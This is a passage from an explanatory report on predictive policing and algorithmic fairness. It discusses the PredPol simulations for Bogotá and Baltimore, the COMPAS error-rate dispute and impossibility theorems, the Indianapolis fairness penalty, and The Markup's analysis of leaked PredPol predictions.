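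The errors did not consistently disadvantage poorer districts. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, got far too few hot spots, while working-class Kennedy got too many. The survey had no data on victims' race, so the simulation can't show whether unequal reporting would disadvantage a racial minority.

American research suggests that policing might make residents less likely to report crime. One study cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that Milwaukee residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, reported less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Another found that people whom the police had stopped or approached were less likely to report later crimes, and that the effect was stronger for African Americans and poorer people. Heavy patrols could therefore lower a neighbourhood's forecast over time, which is perhaps the opposite of what critics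 usually have in mind. They could also leave its crime victims with less help. None of the simulations described here includes this effect on reporting.

Correcting for unequal reporting is harder than correcting for unequal patrols. A department can in principle measure patrol time, but it needs a survey to learn about crimes that nobody reported. Dividing a district's forecasts by its reporting rate raises the forecast for every square by the same factor, though the unreported crimes may be concentrated in only a few squares. Akpinar and colleagues estimated that a full correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of very small areas. Those surveys would also have to record where each crime happened, since most surveys record only where the victim lives.

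### PredPol and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

These studies did not compare predictive software with the ordinary hot-spot maps that police would otherwise use. Semsar and colleagues made that comparison in February 2026 for Baltimore, a largely segregated city whose police had announced plans for predictive policing in 2018. They used the city's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting on 1 January 2019.

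They compared PredPol's model with two hot-spot maps made with kernel density estimation. This method spreads each past crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results, without giving recent crimes extra weight. One map used the previous month's crimes and the other used at least a year's.

In the simulation, a crime entered the records if an officer detected it or someone reported it. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, two officers had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. Semsar and colleagues varied three things:

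- the number of officers, either 40 or 400
- the share of crimes that the public reported, either none or 40%
- the type of crime, either everything in the database or only aggravated assault.

This made eight settings, and they ran each one 20 times.

PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and the second-largest in the other. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of patrols in five settings, and in patrols relative to crime in six. The one-year map usually had the largest gap on both measures. The one-month map was the most uneven from one neighbourhood to another in every setting.

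All three systems also showed feedback. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each gap widened over the 300 days:

| | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On most measures the gaps also changed fastest with PredPol, although the racial gap in share of patrols usually changed fastest with the one-month map. PredPol did better on average over the 300 days, but by the last day the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings, so PredPol might not have stayed ahead in a longer run. Semsar and colleagues stopped the simulation at 300 days because changes in the city's actual crime would then have been hard to separate from the effects of feedback.

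When the simulation used every type of crime in the database, patrols mostly shifted towards white neighbourhoods over time, the opposite of what the Oakland study would suggest. PredPol most often gave too many patrols, relative to crime, to mainly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. When the simulation used only aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, so a drift towards white neighbourhoods often narrowed the racial gap, at least for a while.

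### Why Baltimore differs from Oakland

The type of crime seems to explain much of the difference. In the Baltimore simulation, switching from all crimes to aggravated assault reversed the direction of PredPol's drift, while the other assumptions stayed the same. The "all crimes" data did not include drug possession, because the city's database covers what the FBI calls Part 1 crimes, such as assault, robbery, burglary and theft. Many thefts happen in busy commercial districts. Lum and Isaac used only drug offences, which police in Oakland had recorded overwhelmingly in a few poor, non-white areas.

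The two studies also judged over-policing by different standards. Lum and Isaac compared patrols with a health survey, so they could identify bias already in the police records. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of the crimes committed. If officers had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods before the simulation began, extra patrols there would count as accurate and fair. Semsar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

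They also assumed that residents reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood, which leaves out the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. The simulation gives Black neighbourhoods too many reports if their residents report a smaller share of crimes than this, and too few if they report a larger share. Either error could change which neighbourhoods the patrols shift towards.

The simulation's chance of detection probably exaggerates the feedback. A real officer on patrol is very unlikely to notice half of the burglaries and thefts in a neighbourhood, and police on the scene make only a small share of crime reports. Yet in half of the Baltimore settings, officers' discoveries were the only new records. The simulation also left out deterrence, so extra patrols never reduced crime.

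All eight settings left the feedback on, so some of the drift towards white neighbourhoods may reflect where crime rose or fell during 2019. The racial figures are also hard to compare directly, because Lum and Isaac estimated the share of each racial group living in places that would get extra patrols, while Semsar and colleagues averaged over neighbourhoods regardless of population. A few heavily patrolled downtown areas with few residents could raise the average for white neighbourhoods without much affecting most white people in Baltimore.

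## Competing definitions of fairness, 2016 to 2026

The Oakland and Baltimore simulations produced conflicting results partly because they used different standards of over-policing. A similar dispute had begun in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Like much police software, COMPAS bases its predictions on arrest records, and researchers have since applied the definitions of fairness from that dispute to patrol maps.

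### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, using facts such as age and criminal history but not race. *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

"Machine Bias", a 2016 ProPublica article, opened with two petty thefts in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, and COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated her risk at 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated his risk at 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth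 of electronics.

Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their later arrests. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested him for a new offence within two years, and as flagged if he scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

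| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flagged, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it failed to flag, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score erred against Black people and in favour of white people.

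The vendor, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Northpointe used positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, which was about the same for both races. The scores were also close to calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended about equally often whatever their race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reported that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

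Some critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but the gap in error rates remained when researchers used a cut-off of 8. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its case.

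### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were dividing up the same people differently. ProPublica started with everyone who had not reoffended and asked how many COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with everyone COMPAS had flagged and asked how many had reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the answers depend on each other through the base rate:

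FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, of whom 200 do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%.

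In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The score flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%. The score finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both, but someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

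Broward County could have equalised the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV stayed at 59% for both races, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The county could instead have let the PPV differ. If both races had the error rates of white defendants, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A Black defendant would then have needed to look riskier than a white one to be flagged. Chouldechova thought this kind of trade might be preferable in some cases.

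How much the gap matters depends on what a flag leads to. If flagged defendants are jailed when they would otherwise go free, Black defendants who would not have reoffended are 1.9 times as likely as white ones to be jailed unnecessarily. If a flag leads to an offer of help, the same group is more likely to receive it. Chicago's police described their list of likely shooters and victims as a way to offer help, but often used it for enforcement. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in Broward County. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

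A related theorem covers scores that express a probability instead of a simple yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

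They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate. Suppose the base rates are again 50% and 30%, and reoffenders average 60% in both groups. To bring the overall averages to 50% and 30%, people who don't reoffend must average 40% in the first group and about 17% in the second. The two groups can have equal averages both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders only if every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

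Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so a tool can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's or a police sergeant's. Replacing the software with human judgement would not remove the conflict, and it would make the errors harder to count.

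### One threshold for everyone

One response to the conflict between these measures is to argue that some of them were never good measures of fairness. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors argue that a court should estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it can, then detain everyone whose risk reaches the same threshold. The right threshold depends on how the court weighs the harm of violent crime against the harm of detention. If it considers a violent crime twice as harmful as detaining someone, detention is worthwhile when the chance of such a crime is at least 50%. If it considers the crime four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%.

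Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a single threshold gives the best balance of crime prevented against people detained, provided that the risk estimates are accurate and the burden of detention is the same for everyone. Under the same assumptions, setting a different threshold for each race is the best way to equalise false positive rates or to detain the same share of each group (demographic parity). A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

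They estimated the cost of doing this with data on 3,377 Broward County defendants, using a new model to predict arrests for violent crime. Each rule detained 30% of defendants:

| Rule | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of those detained who would be released under a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
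| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

However, the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent offence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that such gaps in error rates are better evidence of how risk is spread within each group than of a double standard. This is the same infra-marginality problem that affects the hit-rate test for police searches. They also pointed out that a group's false positive rate can fall because police arrest more low-risk people from that group. Suppose that police in Broward County began arresting Black residents for minor drug offences, adding 1,000 low-risk defendants whom COMPAS did not flag and who did not reoffend.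 The number of Black defendants wrongly flagged would still be 805, but the number who did not reoffend would rise from 1,795 to 2,795, so the false positive rate would fall from 45% to 29%.

Their argument also counts against leaving race and sex out of a model on principle. COMPAS did not account for sex in Broward County, and women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A court that applied one cut-off to those scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women. PredPol and the Chicago police described leaving race out of their models as a safeguard, but a model can burden one group unfairly without using race, and including race is sometimes necessary to prevent this.

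Calibration is also a weak safeguard. Suppose that 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The designer uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans based on neighbourhood and ignored applicants' finances. An officer who treats everybody in a prediction box as having the same raised risk makes a similar mistake.

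The single threshold is a good answer to the charge that a tool holds Black people to a harsher standard, if its assumptions are correct. But jail may harm some defendants, such as single parents, more than others, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this could justify different thresholds. They consider errors in the recorded outcome a more serious problem, perhaps the most serious in the field.

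### When arrest stands in for offending

"Reoffending" in all the Broward County figures means a new arrest, which is a proxy label. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups offend, but police catch three-quarters of the offenders in Group A and three-eighths of those in Group B:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 400 | 400 |
| Offenders police arrest | 300 | 150 |
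| Base rate in police records | 30% | 15% |
| Offenders who look innocent in the records | 100 | 250 |

A score calibrated on these arrests will average 30% in Group A and 15% in Group B, although the groups offend equally. If all offenders within a group are equally likely to be caught, a person in Group A with a score of 30% has a 40% chance of offending, because police catch only three in four of that group's offenders. A person in Group B with the same score has an 80% chance of offending. A court that used 30% as its threshold for everyone would therefore flag people in Group A at half the risk it required in Group B.

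An audit that used the same arrest records would not find this. The score would pass Northpointe's test, since equal scores would mean equal chances of arrest. ProPublica's test would be unreliable too, because its count of people who did not reoffend would include the 250 uncaught offenders in Group B. Demographic parity would give the right answer, but only because the two groups in the example offend at the same rate. If they offended at different rates, demographic parity would treat equally risky people differently.

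Chouldechova acknowledged that some of the defendants she counted as not reoffending probably had, since American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police caught reoffenders of one race more often than those of the other, the fairness figures could be misleading.

The extent of racial bias in arrest data depends on the offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are considerably more likely to be arrested than white people who do the same. For violent crime, they cite research in which the racial mix of arrests matched what victims reported and what offenders admitted. Another study found white offenders somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. The gap in violent rearrests in Broward County, 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white ones, therefore probably reflects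 a real difference in offending, though these findings don't rule out some bias.

ProPublica's broader figures are more doubtful because they included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. If police were 30% more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, that alone would produce base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, even if both groups reoffended at the same rate. It is impossible to tell from the COMPAS data whether police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders. Northpointe's defence and Chouldechova's identity are still correct as arithmetic about arrests, but they may not describe who committed crimes.

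Errors in a model's inputs are easier to correct than errors in the outcome it predicts. Suppose a Black man and a white man have sold drugs equally often, but the Black man has more arrests for it. If a model includes race and predicts an outcome that police record accurately, it can learn to give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. A model without race can't make that adjustment. But if the predicted outcome is itself drug arrests, even a model that includes race will rate the Black man as higher risk, because he is more likely to be arrested again.

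### Patrols per head, per crime and per victim

COMPAS rates people, who either reoffend or do not, so researchers can at least use the same method to count its errors. A patrol map has no obvious equivalent. Patrols may protect residents of a prediction box, subject them to unwanted stops, or both, and there is more than one reasonable way to decide how much to patrol a neighbourhood.

In this invented example, a department has 100 patrol hours to divide between two areas:

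| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Crimes in police records | 300 | 700 |
| Residents who were victims of crime | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Hours if equal per head | 20 | 80 |
| Hours if equal per recorded crime | 30 | 70 |
| Hours if equal per victim | 40 | 60 |

A split based on recorded crimes differs here from one based on victims because victims in Area A report less often and many of the crimes in Area B are thefts from shops. If most residents of Area A are Black, the department could call a 30–70 split fair because it follows recorded crime. A critic could say it gives Black residents 50% more than their share per head, and a victims' group could say it gives them too little.

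Allocating patrols equally per resident makes most sense if they are mainly a burden, and allocating them equally per victim makes most sense if they are mainly a service. Patrols can be both, sometimes for different people. For example, a pensioner may ask for patrols, and officers may stop the teenager who lives next door.

Brantingham and colleagues used a per-crime standard when they looked for racial bias in the Los Angeles trial of PredPol. They considered the software fair if there were as many arrests per crime in the boxes it chose as in the boxes analysts chose. Under this rule, twice as many arrests are acceptable in places with twice as much crime. But they counted arrests for every kind of offence, so a burglary forecast that led mainly to drug arrests could still be considered fair.

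In the Baltimore simulation, the racial gap in share of patrols and the gap in patrols relative to crime did not always widen together. A vendor or critic who reports only one of these measures can therefore make the same map look better or worse.

### The Indianapolis penalty

Two of PredPol's founders helped test whether an algorithm could equalise patrols per head. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, fitted an aftershock model to 2012 crime records from Indianapolis. They used it to choose 50 squares, each 300 metres wide, for every day of 2013. They made separate forecasts for serious assault, robbery, burglary and car theft.

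They assumed every chosen square would get the same amount of patrol, and divided each group's share of that patrol by the group's population. Without any correction, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, depending on the crime, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. These figures are projections from past data, since no officers followed the maps. Unlike the model PredPol described to its customers, this one used the racial makeup of each area as an input.

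To reduce the gap, they changed what the model tries to achieve when it estimates its parameters. It normally looks for the values that best fit the past crimes, as measured by a quantity called the log-likelihood. The corrected version instead maximises:

log-likelihood − χF

F adds up the squared differences in patrol per head between each pair of groups. For two groups that receive 3 and 1 units of patrol per head, F is 4, and if the first group's rate falls to 2, F is 1. Large gaps therefore count for much more than small ones. The number χ sets how much accuracy the model can lose in order to reduce F. When χ is zero, racial gaps carry no weight, and when it is high, closing them outweighs almost any loss of accuracy.

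With a high χ, patrols per head were nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents. The chosen squares moved towards downtown and mostly white areas in the north and south of the city.

The correction made the forecasts much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes in the chosen squares by the share of the city's area that those squares covered, so random squares would score 1. The uncorrected model scored 30% to 250% higher than the corrected one, though the corrected model still scored from 6 to over 15.

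They suggested that this might be better than human analysts, who had scored below 3 in Los Angeles. That comparison is weak because the score depends heavily on the city and on how small a share of it the squares cover. By the same measure, the analysts in the Kent trial scored far above 15.

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, found a similar trade-off with a method that limits racial inequality when choosing patrol areas. In a hypothetical case, requiring full equality relative to the residential population meant that the chosen areas contained 17 crimes instead of 30. He expected similarly large losses in many places, and thought the more realistic goal was for a department to be able to promise that its forecasts would not worsen existing disparities.

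Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss depends on whether the crime records are biased. Mohler and colleagues explained that if high crime figures in minority neighbourhoods came from biased arrests, the uncorrected model's accuracy would be partly an illusion, and the penalty could remove some of the bias. If residents there really suffered more crime, the penalty would take protection away from them. They did not try to determine which was true in Indianapolis. Most records of burglary, robbery and car theft begin with a victim's report, so it seems more likely that residents really suffered more crime, although victims in different areas may not report equally often.

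PredPol did not adopt the change. Its chief executive told The Markup that the alternative would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". This is a reasonable objection to full equality per head, and it had already appeared in the study. It is a less convincing reason to reject any correction at all, since χ can take any value and a small penalty might have narrowed the gap with less loss of protection.

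The company also did not send the study to the police departments that used its software, which made them less likely to learn that they had a trade-off to consider. The chief executive said it "was an academic study conducted independently of PredPol", but two of its five authors were company founders who sat on PredPol's board.

Even a perfectly even distribution of patrols would not guarantee equal treatment, because the penalty is based on where people live, not whom officers stop. In New York, officers had stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than white people even in mostly white areas. Sending more patrols downtown might equalise the figures for residents, but the people stopped there could still be disproportionately Black.

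### Tolerances, and what parity leaves out

More recent work has looked for compromises instead of exact equality. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposed minimising total error, weighted by how bad each kind of error is, while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small margin of each other, such as five percentage points. Somebody has to set these weights openly. If missing a dangerous person is judged ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the calculation has to include that figure, and the public can dispute it.

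Allowing a margin makes the problem easier to solve, especially when there are many groups. Race, sex, religion and education can be combined into hundreds of subgroups, and exact equality among all of them may be impossible. But a rule about false negatives does not directly protect people who would not have offended. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the score had a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, so it would satisfy this rule perfectly even though its false positive rates were 40% and 17%. COMPAS would fail the rule because its false negative rates were 20 points apart.

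Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that biased data can make any rule of this kind fail. A police department that arrests only some offenders doesn't know its true false negative rate, so keeping the recorded rates within five points may leave a much larger gap between the true rates. They recommend transparency, decisions that respond to people's needs, and definitions of fairness tailored to each use.

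No one has found a way around the mathematical conflict between fairness measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the COMPAS dispute as a choice between two measures that cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ, and concludes that both sides were right. More scholars now doubt that choosing the right measure would settle the matter. Chouldechova had already written that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

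*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that both sides in 2016 examined COMPAS on its own and paid little attention to the bail and sentencing decisions it fed into. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for moving from formal fairness, which compares outcomes at a single decision, to substantive fairness, which also considers the inequalities behind the data and what the authorities do with a prediction. For example, if a county released most defendants and reminded them of court dates, a false positive would do much less harm, even if the false positive rates stayed unequal.

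Corbett-Davies and Goel start from the opposite position but partly agree. They want tools to estimate risk as accurately as possible and policymakers to decide how to act on the estimates. A 20% chance of violence does not by itself justify jailing someone, and policymakers might choose some form of support instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel worry that building a parity rule into the score confuses estimating risk with deciding how to respond. Critics, however, fear that an accurate score will make the harsher response look inevitable.

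Even if a forecast of drug possession were accurate and equally reliable for every race, people could still object to searching anyone for small amounts of marijuana. A department could also equalise patrols per head by sending more officers to white neighbourhoods without removing any from Black ones. The racial gap in patrols would disappear, but Black residents would face as many stops as before.

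## Who was targeted and who was arrested, 2018 to 2023

The simulations of Oakland, Baltimore and Indianapolis estimated where software would have sent the police. Other researchers and two news outlets studied cities where officers actually received PredPol's maps, to find out which neighbourhoods the software marked, whom officers arrested there, and whether marking an area changed anything. Hardly any department had usable records of where its officers went, so none of this work could fully connect the forecasts to arrests.

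### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

In the Los Angeles trial, a random draw decided each day whether officers received the software's map or a crime analyst's. If the software steered officers towards minority residents more than the analysts did, Black and Latino people should have made up a larger share of arrests on the software's days. Brantingham and colleagues, two of them PredPol founders, compared the numbers of Black, Latino and white people arrested on the two kinds of day in each of the three divisions, then pooled the results. They found no significant difference in the racial mix. If the software had no effect on that mix, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time (p = 0.70). For arrests inside the boxes, the corresponding probability was 40%.

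This shows only that any difference between the shares was too small for the trial to detect, not that they were equal. The trial also compared the software with existing practice, not with unbiased policing. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people arrested on the analysts' days were Black, and that unbiased policing would have produced 40. Software that also produced 60 would pass the test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not determine from their analysis whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

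The trial also could not detect a decision to move officers from a mostly white part of the city to a mostly Black one, because each division got 20 boxes a day under either map. It could detect a shift from one neighbourhood to another within a division.

The total number of arrests hardly changed in Foothill and North Hollywood, and was slightly lower on the software's days in Southwest. Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests when the software had chosen the places. More crimes also happened in the software's boxes, so Brantingham and colleagues divided arrests by crimes:

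| Arrests per reported crime | Analyst's boxes | Software's boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% | 0.75 |

By this standard the software did no worse than the analysts, and in Foothill it did better. But a box chosen by the software still had twice as many arrests as one chosen by an analyst.

By the researchers' own figures, only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public ended in an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues thought it improbable that the software had increased stops and searches without increasing arrests, because officers would have had to arrest a smaller share of the people they stopped. That is reasonable for a large increase, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed in the arrest data if most stops led to nothing, as they had in New York.

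### The leaked predictions

The trial covered three divisions of one city, and PredPol did not release the forecasts it sold to other departments. Gizmodo reporters found 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions through a link on the Los Angeles police's website to online storage that the company had left without a password. The Markup analysed them with Gizmodo and published the results in 2021. It kept only American city and county forces with at least six months of data, and removed predictions from periods when a force was not using the software. This left more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 jurisdictions, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

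The reporters matched the centre of each prediction box to a *census block group*, a cluster of blocks with 600 to 3,000 residents. This was the smallest area for which the census had recent figures on race and income. They ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions, then compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

| Number of jurisdictions, out of 38 | Black | Latino | White |
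|---|---|---|---|
| Group over-represented in the most-targeted areas | 25 | 21 | 8 |
| Group over-represented in the least-targeted areas | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Most of the group lived in areas targeted less than the median | 4 | 7 | 20 |

In Salisbury, Maryland, for example, about 26% of residents in the median block group were Black, compared with about 51% in the most-targeted ones.

The last row of the table is better evidence that the software concentrated on Black and Latino people than that it spared white people, though it has been widely read as showing the latter. If predictions had nothing to do with race, and block groups were about equally populous, most members of any racial or ethnic group would live in the less-targeted half of block groups in roughly 19 of the 38 jurisdictions. Most white residents did so in 20 jurisdictions, about as expected, but most Black residents did so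 in only four.

The pattern was consistent across jurisdictions, but the correlations within them were fairly weak. In the median jurisdiction, the correlation between a block group's predictions and its Black population was 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1. For white residents it was −0.26, and for households earning under $45,000 it was 0.27. The Markup analysed race and income separately, so these figures can't show whether predictions still correlated with race among equally poor neighbourhoods.

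A prediction box is about the size of one block, but a block group contains 28 blocks on average, so block-group averages could overstate or understate the Black or Latino share of the blocks targeted. The Markup checked this with older block-level data for 135 block groups whose population had changed little since 2010. In 36 of the 46 that were mostly white, the software most often marked blocks with a higher Black or Latino share than the rest. In one mostly white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where nearly all the residents were Latino. The main analysis may therefore understate the disparity, although these 135 were only 2% of the block groups.

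The trend did not hold in ten jurisdictions. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for car parks at shops and sports fields in affluent white areas. The Markup had to classify these predictions by who lived nearby, though few of those residents may have met an officer there. The same problem affects predictions for busy streets in poor neighbourhoods, where some of the people police encounter live elsewhere.

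Public housing was among the most heavily targeted places. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days, or about five a day. Police made 31 arrests there in that time. Four were for assault or domestic violence, and most of the others were for drug possession or outstanding warrants. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions. The extra shifts explain some of the volume, but not why the software targeted that complex.

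### Whether the boxes led to arrests

To find out whether the predictions affected arrests, The Markup asked 43 agencies for records. Most refused, but eleven supplied arrest data, and the reporters checked whether each arrest happened within 250 feet of the centre of a box on the day of the prediction. Officers arrested people in these places at about the same rate whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

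This is compatible with the doubling of arrests in Los Angeles, because the Los Angeles figures compare places chosen by the software with places chosen by analysts, while The Markup's figures compare the same places on different days. Both results would follow if the software picked locations where officers already made many arrests and the prediction itself added few or none. In all 11 departments, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in Salisbury they had nearly seven times as many.

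A more mundane explanation is that officers often ignored the maps. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, where the software did poorly in The Markup's later accuracy test, showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions. Portage, Michigan, supplied such records for only two days out of nearly three years. When The Markup asked departments whether a prediction had ever led to an arrest, most did not answer, and the rest said no or that they knew of none. The leak is therefore very weak evidence of what police did as a result of the predictions, though it is strong evidence of where the software told them to patrol.

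### Population or victims

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that its analysis used "erroneous" and "incomplete" data. He pointed to Jacksonville's extra shifts and to reports the company had generated for testing after departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside each department's dates of use. MacDonald also argued that the software had no information about who lived in an area. If some places received more boxes, he said, it was because residents there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate".

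Ugwudike, who studies the design of such tools, calls the first part of this defence the "bias elimination fallacy", the belief that removing race from a tool makes it neutral. The second part is harder to dismiss, but residents may report more crimes because they suffer more crime or, as in some districts of Bogotá, because they are more willing to call the police.

The Markup compared predictions with population, an approach that treats patrols mainly as a burden. It cited a 2019 study which found that Black boys did worse at school if they came from small areas where a New York programme had sent large numbers of officers. MacDonald compared predictions with reported crime. Neither compared them with victimisation, which would require a survey of victims in each neighbourhood, like the one in Bogotá. The American national survey is far too small to provide figures for individual block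 groups.

An easier check would be to compare how often predictions came true in Black and white neighbourhoods. If they came true less often in Black neighbourhoods, the software would be over-targeting Black residents even by the company's own standard. The Markup could not do this in 2021 because the leaked files listed predictions but not the crimes that followed. MacDonald offered to let the reporters run the software on public crime data instead of reporting on the leak, but they declined.

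His argument fails for departments that used the software to predict drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences. MacDonald replied that the company advised departments against including offences without clear victims, but that departments made their own decisions. The company's assurance that it did not forecast drug crime was therefore not true for all of its customers. Piscataway police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the per-capita rate for white people.

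*Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the emphasis on racial bias has distracted people from who benefits from policing, who bears its burdens, and whether those affected consent. This is a useful correction. In Elgin, Illinois, one of the 38 jurisdictions, contact with the police could lead to eviction, even when it involved only a tenant's guest. Population and crime figures don't show how many tenants would accept that risk in exchange for more patrols.

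### A change in the recipe, November 2019

In *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), the economist Ranae Jabri estimated how a prediction box affects the area inside it. The study covered an unnamed American jurisdiction that used PredPol and had over a million residents. On each day shift, officers in every district received a map of the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk and were told to visit them between calls.

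Until 20 November 2019, the software based that risk on thefts from cars, stolen vehicles, robberies, assaults and reports of shots fired. From that date it also used burglaries of homes and businesses. The official in charge told Jabri that the change had come about randomly. Officers saw the same kind of map as before. PredPol kept calculating the old list in the background but sent it to no one.

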